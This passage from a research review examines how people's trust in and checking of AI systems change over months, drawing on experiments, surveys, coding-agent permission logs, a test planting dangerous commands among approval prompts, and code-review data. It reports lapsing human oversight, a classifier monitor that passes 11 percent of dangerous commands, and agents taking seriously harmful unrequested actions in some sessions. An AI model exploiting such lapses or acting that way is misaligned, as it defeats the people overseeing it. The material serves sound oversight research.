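The model stayed the same throughout, so trust rose through either learning or drift. Some learning is likely, since trust rose most among people who started with less of it and then saw the model work. But an essay has no correct answer to compare the model's text with, and Park and colleagues suggest that writers took each fluent passage as a success, which would raise trust whether or not the passage was good. They didn't measure how carefully people read the model's text, so it's unclear whether people checked it less as their trust rose.

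### Reliance after errors

People who partly trust an AI system may also stop using it after a single error. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's errors affect whether people follow it later. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

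The table shows the share of people who switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, this conversation was about a question the participant felt unsure of. In the third, it was about a question the participant had answered correctly and with high confidence, so the model's answer was always wrong.

| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each conversation | Model right in the first four | Model wrong in the first four |
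|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants learned the right answers, four errors in a row by the model greatly reduced their reliance on it but didn't end it. Unsure participants still switched to the model's answer 61 percent of the time, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They had been right on only about half of the questions they felt unsure about, so following the model's advice on those questions reduced their accuracy only slightly on average in that experiment.

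Without feedback, errors had no clear effect on later reliance. The difference between 38 and 48 percent in the last row could easily be chance. People did notice at least some of the errors, though. In the early conversations of the second experiment, they accepted the model's claims 53 percent of the time when the claims were false and 83 percent when they were true. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed the model just as readily after false claims as after true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. D'Cruz's warning that distrust tends to spread doesn't apply here, because doubting one answer didn't make people rely on the model less for the next question.

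The no-checking loop requires that reliance stay high when people don't find out about errors. Reliance stayed high in these experiments, but the experimenters decided who received feedback, so the results don't show whether people who trusted the model more would have looked up fewer answers by themselves.

A good track record can also make a model's errors more persuasive. After the model had given four answers that feedback confirmed were right, it talked 67 percent of people out of a correct answer, though their average confidence in that answer had been 95 percent. When people got no feedback on the same record, only 38 percent switched. Participants had some reason to doubt themselves, since 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. But a bookkeeper whose assistant has just been right four times might give way even about a dinner she remembers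 attending.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust in language models and then lose it, rather than building it up. In their fourth experiment, 83 percent of people switched to the model's answer the first time it differed from their own. Many participants therefore began close to full reliance, so their reliance had little room to grow gradually. They may have brought this attitude from earlier use of chatbots, which a five-conversation experiment can't show.

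The fourth experiment also compared the model with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. In the fifth conversation, 90 percent of people followed a model that had always been right, and 55 percent followed one that had been right half the time. With human advisers, 51 percent followed one who had always been right, and 45 percent followed one who had been right half the time. Errors reduced reliance on the model more than reliance on humans, as researchers on "algorithm aversion" would expect, but people still followed the model that was right half the time slightly more often than the human with a perfect record.

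None of the four experiments paid participants extra for accuracy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) made reliance cost money in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

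Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average earnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. By that standard, participants bid too little for the best tool, and their bids fell by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

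Users seem to have been cautious and adjusted slowly rather than given up on the tool. However, they had to write their own instructions for it, so a low bid might reflect doubts about their own skill. An average bid of 21 cents could also include some people who bid nothing. Because everyone saw at least one error, the experiment can't show how much the first error matters.

### Whether trust recovers

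How much an error lowers trust depends partly on how surprising it is. *Learning to Trust* (2026) estimated how strongly each right or wrong answer changed users' basic trust in an AI that reported its confidence. When the AI was overconfident, this learning rate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one, so trust fell faster than it rose. When the AI was underconfident, the rates were 0.14 and 0.51, so trust rose faster. Most chatbots sound confident, so their users are probably closer to the overconfident case, provided they find out about the errors.

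*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model makes up, had affected their trust. Forty-nine percent said their trust hadn't changed, 20 percent said it had fallen slightly and 31 percent said it had fallen significantly. Some of the last group hadn't known about hallucinations until they saw an example in the survey. Only 3 percent expressed unrestricted trust, and many said they trusted a model less when more depended on the answer, which is partial trust in scope. But people may not act as cautiously as they say they do, since the participants who rated a model 2.5 out of 7 still followed it.

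Few people reject a chatbot outright after one mistake. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted users' reactions to different kinds of chatbot error. After a hallucination, 18 percent of reactions expressed distrust, while 20 percent made trust conditional on the chatbot's future performance. After an ordinary factual error, the figures were 9 and 12 percent. These are statements of intention, and someone who says her trust depends on future performance may never check it.

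How an error comes to light also affects trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot made an error, and then the chatbot itself, a webpage or another chatbot corrected it. All three corrected participants' beliefs equally well, but only self-correction preserved the first chatbot's credibility, because people took it as a sign of honesty. Even then, some participants' trust remained below its earlier level. A bookkeeper who finds an assistant's error by opening a receipt sees no such sign of honesty, so her trust may fall further than if the assistant had admitted the mistake.

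Neither Jones and colleagues nor Anthis and colleagues followed the errors with a run of good answers, so their experiments can't show whether reliance returns to its old level. Lee's plant operators regained trust over several trials after a fault, but they could watch the plant recover. In a comparable test with a chatbot, researchers would have to continue long after the error and record whether people who had stopped using it ever tried it again.

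## Surveys and studies that follow users over months

Only a few studies have followed the same AI users for longer than a laboratory session.

### Store managers who delegate to AI

The most direct evidence on whether people move away from partial trust comes from a study of 875 store managers who could delegate tasks to an AI system. To estimate how each manager's willingness to delegate changed over time, the researchers used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a person's unseen state from a sequence of their actions.

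In a model of this kind, each manager is always in one of a few states, such as low, medium or high willingness. The model includes the probability that a manager in each state will delegate and the probability that she will move to a different state before the next period. The researchers choose the probabilities that best fit the observed decisions.

The second set determines whether the middle group lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that all 875 managers start with medium willingness. Each month, 20 percent of those in the middle move to low willingness and 20 percent to high, while 5 percent of those at either extreme return to the middle. After six months about 119 managers are still in the middle, and in the long run about 97 are. If the rates were reversed, so that 40 percent of those at the extremes and 5 percent of those in the middle moved each month, about 778 would be in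 the middle in the long run.

The actual managers showed signs of polarisation. Those who recognised what the AI could do were very willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its role. The researchers also found a feedback loop like those in the formal models. Managers kept appraising the AI's performance, which changed how willing they were to delegate, and that willingness then affected how capable they thought the AI was.

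Willingness could affect that judgment in two ways. A manager who delegates more sees more of the AI's results, as in the no-use loop. Or she may judge the same results more kindly because she has already committed to the AI. Showing reluctant managers what the AI would have done could weaken the first effect but might do little about the second.

The researchers drew on instance-based learning theory, which holds that people decide by recalling how similar situations turned out, and that they recall recent and frequent ones most easily. On this theory, a manager who stopped delegating in spring would still base her decisions in autumn on the failures she saw in spring, because she would have no newer experiences to recall.

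Managers who were more willing to delegate also tended to perform better, so they were probably not just overrelying, although good managers may also be quicker to see what an AI system can do.

This is the best evidence so far that users move away from partial trust over time, but it has two weaknesses. A model with a few states sorts everyone into a few groups even if willingness to delegate varies smoothly, so the groups are partly a product of the method. High delegation also doesn't rule out checking, since a manager who delegates nearly everything may still check half of it.

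### Six surveys of the same Americans

WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarises a study that surveyed more than 1,000 Americans six times over ten months. They became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or disclose information to it. The decline was pronounced in personal matters, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly steady.

The description matches a panel that the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research institute, ran from September 2024 to July 2025. According to Luther and Kimmerle's *Handing over the Pen?*, the panel measured willingness to delegate writing in its first wave. Participants chose, on a four-point scale, how much AI help they would want with each of eight writing tasks, some personal and some professional.

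The summary interprets the decline as people calibrating their use of AI rather than simply getting used to it. But calibration depends on how well the AI did these tasks, which a survey of preferences can't show. Someone may stop having a chatbot write her condolence letters because she has decided she ought to write them herself, even if its letters are faultless and she thinks it is as reliable as before.

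The result for professional writing looks more like lasting partial trust, because the amount of help people wanted stayed fairly constant, and they still wanted some. But this is a group average, so opposite changes in individuals could have cancelled out.

Many participants also dropped out. Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, reports that the panel shrank from 1,007 people to 514, while the share who used AI rose from 76 to 89 percent. The first wave had 766 users and 241 non-users, and the last had 459 users and 55 non-users. The share of users could have risen without anyone taking up AI if 60 percent of the users stayed in the panel but only 23 percent of the non-users did.

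The decline in willingness to delegate is harder to explain by dropout. Non-users probably want less AI help than users, so losing them should have raised the average. If that is right, willingness among those who stayed fell by at least as much as the average did.

The questions about trust have a different problem. According to Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*, the panel asked participants in each wave about their current favorite AI system. A user who lost trust in one assistant and switched to another would then rate the new one, so her ratings could stay steady even if she lost trust in several assistants in turn.

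Trust and positive attitudes towards AI predicted willingness to delegate throughout the ten months, according to WRKdefined. This may mean only that people who trust AI more are also more willing to delegate, not that a person becomes less willing when her own trust falls. In *Tool or Social Actor?*, another analysis of the panel, Klein and Utz studied active users over four waves. In each wave, enjoyment and perceived intelligence helped explain why people who saw AI as a tool and people who saw it as a social actor differed in how credible they found it. But when Klein and Utz separated lasting differences between people from changes in each person over time, they found no support for the same chain of effects within individuals.

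### Students who used Copilot for ten days

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students for a much shorter time but recorded how each student's trust changed. The students first attended an 80-minute lecture on GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. The instructor showed cases where it was right and where it was wrong, and the students tried it on a small task. They then had ten days to use Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

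After the lecture, 49 percent of the students said their trust in Copilot had risen and 17 percent said it had fallen. After the project, 39 percent said their trust had risen since the project began and 37 percent said it had fallen. Of the 35 students who reported a rise after the lecture, 17 reported a further rise after the project and 14 reported a fall.

The students all used Copilot for the same assignment but had different experiences with it. Among those whose trust rose during the project, 57 percent mentioned correct code from Copilot. Among those whose trust fell, 54 percent mentioned incorrect code, and the same share said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do what it can't. One student had to find the right file by hand after Copilot repeatedly failed to identify it.

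Students also rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for five of them:

| Statement | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust Copilot's output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I understand Copilot well enough to predict what it will do | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
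| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

Overall trust rose by only 0.19 points, and neither step of the rise was statistically significant. These averages don't show that about three quarters of the students reported a change in trust during the project, split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

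The third and fourth statements suggest that students were learning rather than drifting, as one would hope of new users. The students felt much better able to predict what Copilot would do, but were hardly more willing to believe output they weren't sure of. However, Shah and colleagues didn't test the students' predictions, so this confidence may have been mistaken. Ten days is also too short for checking to become tedious, and students who expect a grade for a project have a good reason to keep testing its code.

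### How trust and reliance develop with familiarity

Kahr's doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), combines four experiments with interviews. In three, people made repeated legal decisions with AI advice, and one of the three experiments compared the effects of early and late errors. In the fourth, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed. The interviews were with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years.

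Trust and reliance were related, but they developed differently over time, so neither can stand in for the other.

According to the dissertation, some early experiences anchored people's behavior, so they temporarily relied on the AI too much or too little after its performance changed. If this effect also fades over longer periods, that counts against Hila's argument that people's starting attitudes determine how they end up using AI. The result for store managers supports the argument, since they seem to have moved further apart over time. The two results are compatible if first impressions fade only when people keep seeing the AI's work, because participants in an experiment receive its advice in every session, while a manager can stop asking for it.

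People also became more tolerant of errors as they got to know an AI system. The dissertation concludes that trust can recover, though recovery may not always be appropriate. This tolerance could mean either that trust is stable or that it is drifting. Suppose the bookkeeper checks every batch for two weeks after her first bad error, but for only two days after her fifth. Two days may be enough if she has learned that such errors come one at a time. But if the error rate hasn't changed and she has only stopped being shocked, her trust is drifting. To tell which, a researcher would need to know whether errors tend to cluster and whether the bookkeeper knows this.

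### Whether people who trust more check less

The no-checking loop occurs only if trust reduces checking. *Verification Without Distrust* looked for this link in a survey of 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. Thirty-seven percent agreed that they generally trusted a chatbot's answers, and 67 percent agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, so people who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say they checked.

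Asked which kinds of output they always verified, 68 percent of participants chose facts, 52 percent numbers, 48 percent work-related output and 37 percent creative ideas. Only 8.5 percent said they rarely verified anything. Aung Pyae concludes from the survey that many users check output routinely, whether or not they distrust the chatbot.

Partial trust is more likely to last if checking is routine, because users would keep checking even if their trust grew. One participant usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, but always checked its answer. Nguyen treats trust as an unquestioning attitude, so on his account this participant may only have been relying on the chatbot, but the participant evidently saw no contradiction in what he did.

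The evidence for this hopeful reading is weak, though. Five participants gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, which suggests that they weren't reading the questions. Without these five, the correlation was −0.12, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Answers to single questions are also noisy. If 40 percent of the variation in the answers to each question were noise, a true correlation of −0.47 would show up as −0.28, the lower end of that interval, so a fairly strong link between trust and checking is still possible.

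The correlation could also be close to zero because two effects cancel out. Trust may lead people to check less, while checking a mostly accurate chatbot leads them to trust it more. To separate the effects, a researcher would have to survey the same people repeatedly and see whether a rise in trust comes before a fall in checking.

### What long-term users describe

For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used language models. They describe a cycle that begins when a failure, such as an invented fact, makes a student aware of a risk. She then tries to reduce it, for instance by verifying outputs or no longer using the model for certain tasks. She accepts the risk that remains, justifying this by the time she saves, for example, until another failure starts the cycle again.

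If a student's checking returns to about the same level each time, this cycle resembles the bookkeeper's stable pattern. If each justification lets her accept slightly more risk than the last, the cycle would gradually move her towards full reliance. Each student gave only one interview, so the study can't show which happens.

Many of the students felt that language models harmed their writing, thinking or skills, but they feared falling behind colleagues who used them, so their continued use also wasn't a sign of trust. This kind of pressure can keep reliance steady while trust falls, and it could weaken checking, as in Hila's prisoner's dilemma.

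In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, the survey of users in German-speaking countries, 68 percent of users said they had encountered hallucinations and 14 percent weren't sure. Most of those who had noticed hallucinations said they recognized them by their poor content, so they may have missed the plausible ones, which do the most harm.

About one in nine users deliberately trusted a model less on important questions. One of them trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70 to 80 percent if it had to be correct. Taken literally, this is incoherent, because an answer is no more likely to be right when less depends on it. The participant probably meant that unimportant answers aren't worth checking, which is sensible. A survey that measures only trust would record this as a difference in belief, when the real difference is in how much the person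 would do to avoid an error.

### Surveys of trust and checking

Large surveys usually question different people each time, or everyone only once. They can't show how individuals change, but they show how common different attitudes are. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 66 percent used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. Many people must therefore use AI without being willing to trust it, as some of the graduate students did.

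Estimates of how many people check AI output vary widely. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a global study by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. More than half also reported mistakes at work from relying on AI too much. A survey by the consultancy EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. Yet 67 percent of the frequent users in *Verification Without Distrust* said they double-checked.

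These surveys differ in both their samples and their questions. The bookkeeper checks some tasks and not others, so she could truthfully say that she relies on AI output without verifying it, that she regularly verifies it, and that she double-checks before acting on anything important. To measure partial trust in a survey, researchers would have to ask people how many of the last ten outputs of a given kind they had checked, and how.

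Frequent use doesn't seem to give people a much better understanding of AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Among daily users of AI, 82 percent said they understood the basics. But daily users correctly judged an average of only 49 percent of 12 statements about AI, compared with 48 percent for all respondents. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that "use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". A single survey can't establish that use raises confidence, since confident people may use AI more. But the results are a reason to doubt the Copilot students' growing belief that they could predict what the tool would do.

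Public attitudes to AI have also changed. In Germany, the Weizenbaum Institute found that the share of people with a positive view of AI rose from 27 percent in 2023 to 37 percent in 2025. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025. Expressions of trust slightly outnumbered expressions of distrust, and the balance shifted around major model releases. We can learn little about partial trust in individuals from an overall balance, and the people who post may change from year to year.

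### Dropout and self-report

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at one German campus over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52 percent (11 of 21 people) in the first survey to 96 percent (22 of 23) in the last. Some people left between surveys and others joined, so the rise may partly reflect who took part. The study is weak evidence of rising use and even weaker evidence about trust.

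The table compares the studies that surveyed or observed people repeatedly.

| Study | People | Span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store managers | 875 | Not comparable in months | Signs of splitting between more and less delegation |
| Panel summarised by WRKdefined | Over 1,000 at the start | 10 months | Falling willingness to delegate, but steady for professional writing |
| Shah and colleagues | 71 | About 10 days | Small average rise, with individuals moving both ways |
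| *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* | Several samples | Up to 2 weeks in the experiments | Early anchoring, then more tolerance of errors |
| Hümmer and colleagues | 21 to 36 per wave | 6 months | Rising use |

One study shows people diverging, one shows mostly falling willingness, and one weakly suggests rising use. The Copilot study shows both a slight overall rise and a divergence between users, while Kahr's dissertation shows no single direction. Only the panel's average for professional writing suggests a steady middle level. None of these results shows how often the same people checked AI output from month to month, so the no-checking loop remains untested over the periods that matter for it.

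Dropout probably makes disuse look rarer than it is, because people who have given up on AI have little reason to keep answering questions about it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users give up on AI during a year. If three quarters of them leave the study and a quarter of the other 800 do, the final survey will include 50 people who gave up and 600 who didn't. Disuse will then appear to affect about 8 percent of users instead of 20 percent.

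Researchers often check whether dropouts have biased a study by comparing those who left with those who stayed. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI*, a study of employees' dependence on AI, retained 1,108 of its 1,212 participants for a year. Those who left had not been significantly more or less dependent on AI at the start. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show what happened to them afterwards. An employee who stopped using AI after a bad error in the fourth month could have been as dependent on it as her colleagues in the first month.

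Self-reports can hide drift even when every participant stays in the study and answers honestly. Suppose the bookkeeper checks 10 of the 50 items that the assistant sorts in her first month. A year later it sorts 500, and she checks 25. She may well say, correctly, that she checks more items than before, but the share she checks has fallen from 20 percent to 5 percent. Researchers won't detect the decline by asking how often she checks unless they also ask how much the assistant produces.

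Repeated surveys may also change the people who answer them. After seeing the example in the hallucination survey, one participant wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT. People who answer questions about AI errors every two months are regularly reminded to check AI output, unlike ordinary users, so panel surveys may make partial trust look more durable than it is.

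## Records of people overseeing deployed systems

Software logs record what people do, so researchers don't have to rely on self-reports. The most detailed records of people checking automated systems come from programming, where AI agents edit files and run commands, and from cars that steer themselves while the driver is supposed to watch the road.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

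Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code by default asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Users could turn on full auto-approval to let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

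These figures could mean that oversight erodes as users tire of requests that are nearly always harmless and stop reading them. Users would then interrupt more only because they no longer have a chance to refuse each step. Or users may have moved from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong. Anthropic prefers the second explanation and argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

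The extra interruptions could occur without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupt 21 percent of turns with auto-approval on and 1 percent with it off. If the share of auto-approved turns rises from 20 to 40 percent, the average interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 percent. Testing whether experienced users watch more closely would require comparing them with new users who have the same setting.

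The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of how many errors users catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The increase in auto-approval may not reflect changes in individual users either. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. New users also had to switch it on, so part of the increase may come from people finding a setting they already wanted.

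Records from Anthropic's own staff fit better with a justified change in trust. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell 39 percent, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the success rate had risen from 30 to 60 percent, for example, failures would have fallen by a similar 43 percent. But the intervention figures cover all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, and nobody measured how many errors the staff missed.

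The logs for the wider group of users are consistent with either drift or justified change, because they record which form of oversight people chose but not how often the agent was wrong or how many of its errors people caught.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since attentive users would do the same if 97 percent of the actions were acceptable. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, which is one argument for plan review as a remedy for careless approval. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and they seldom have a preference about a routine command.

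An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93 percent of prompts. The share they rejected therefore fell from 7 to 3 percent between the two posts. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions.

To measure how well people catch bad actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

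Unlike the usage logs, this test measures the detection rate directly. However, Anthropic published it to support adding an auto mode to its product. In this mode, a second AI system, called a classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something. A developer might read more carefully when her own database is at risk. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

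Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17 to 5 percent is a difference between two groups of people. The testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the drop is drift within a session, because the later commands were no less dangerous.

Fifty harmless prompts would not justify such a drop for someone working on her own project. Suppose reading a prompt takes ten seconds, a dangerous command would waste five hours, and she would catch 80 percent of such commands by reading. By the checking rule, she should keep reading unless fewer than about 1 command in 1,400 is dangerous, and she can't learn from 50 prompts that the rate is that low. But the test doesn't establish a decline over months. Someone who starts every morning at 17 percent and ends every afternoon at 5 percent is tiring over the day,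 and that daily pattern could stay the same for years.

Many users have stopped seeing some of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved certain shell commands in advance, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A tired user may read the next prompt more carefully after a night's sleep, but a user who has written such a rule sees no prompt for those commands and relies on the agent completely until she remembers to change the rule.

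Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

The software developer Simon Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out that auto mode still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. The testers would have been little help with these, since they refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

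Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. If logs show more automatic approval after that date, the reason may be the new default rather than growing trust.

### Reviewers who approve more AI-written code

Permission prompts cover what an agent does while it works. Programmers also review the code it produces, usually as a pull request, a proposed change that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews written over seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order, divided them into ten equal parts, and combined the parts across reviewers.

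| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The change is smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, where approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Fifty-two percent of people approved more in the second half, 28 percent approved less and 20 percent stayed the same.

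Yu and colleagues tested several explanations other than habituation. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Pull requests from AI agents did not get shorter, so a drop in length doesn't explain why more were approved. Among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts (9 to 10 percentage points) for three agents, so an improvement in a single agent can't explain the result.

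None of these controls rules out that AI-written code improved in general, which would also lead reviewers to approve more AI-written pull requests but not more human-written ones. A pull request can improve without getting shorter, and all the main agents in the study received updates during 2025.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from Yu and colleagues, who fitted a model to each of 343 reviewers and found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, but hardly at all with the date. An improved agent should win more approvals from everyone after the same date, regardless of their experience. However, each reviewer's experience and the date increase together, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers who also write the agent's instructions may get better at writing them with experience, which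 would improve the code they receive.

Yu and colleagues nevertheless favor habituation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have checked the code as thoroughly as before. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people have less to say about code they approve. Suppose approvals never included comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4. The rise in approvals would then reduce the overall average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, which is almost the entire observed fall. If approvals averaged 0.3 comments, the overall average would still fall by about 14 percent. Reviewers could therefore have read the code as carefully as before and written fewer comments because they found less to criticize.

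The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time in the queue, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. The rise may mean that reviewers had a growing backlog, which could lead them to hurry.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so their results could show either drift or justified change. To tell which, independent reviewers could look for defects in a random sample of early and late pull requests, without knowing the dates or the original decisions. If late approvals contained more defects than early ones, and the agents' code had not got worse overall, the original reviewers had become less careful.

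### Trust, fatigue and deadlines

Logs don't record why someone approved an action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the survey respondents, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8 percent said they watched an agent less once it had worked reliably. But 42.1 percent said they sometimes skimped on reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

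One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". Another read every request and found it exhausting. A third said that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust. They warn designers not to treat past approvals as evidence of what users want approved in future.

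Whether a decline in checking counts as drift depends partly on the reason for it. Reliable work can justify checking less. A deadline isn't evidence that the agent is reliable, but it leaves the user less time to spare, so checking less until it passes may be sensible. It becomes drift if the user doesn't go back to checking afterward.

Still, 76.6 percent of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. This is partial trust that depends on the stakes. But the paid testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so people may be less selective in practice than they believe.

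In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61 percent, so careful code review didn't reliably go with careful approval of actions. A developer whose code review suggests only partial trust in an agent can therefore still let it take some actions on her computer with little scrutiny.

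If experienced users watch agents instead of approving each step, people who grant more autonomy should compensate with other kinds of oversight. Wu and colleagues found no sign that they did so by reviewing actions more closely or using safeguards such as restricted access. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. However, 57 percent of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, and the survey didn't establish whether the developers who approved most freely were among the closest watchers.

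Watching also protects better against some failures than others. Developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 percent), while 34 percent intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A wrong approach can take minutes to develop, which gives the user time to notice, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before the user can stop it.

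How much autonomy developers granted also depended much more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between people explained 27.6 percent of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1 percent. This is a warning about partial trust in scope, because the activity should have mattered more if developers matched autonomy to risk in similar ways. Some of the remaining variation, however, may come from people who ranked the activities differently.

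Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also felt more pressure to keep up with others.

### Drivers who get used to automated steering

Some cars can steer and control their speed on a highway but still need the driver to watch the road and take over if something goes wrong. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent such cars to volunteers for about a month and filmed them.

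Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied 29 people who drove a Volvo with the Pilot Assist system. Volvo updated the software twice during the research, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups, one for each version. The table gives the share of highway driving time that drivers spent on distractions such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Driving by hand, weeks 1–2 | Driving by hand, weeks 3–4 |
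|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 people) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 people) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 people) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

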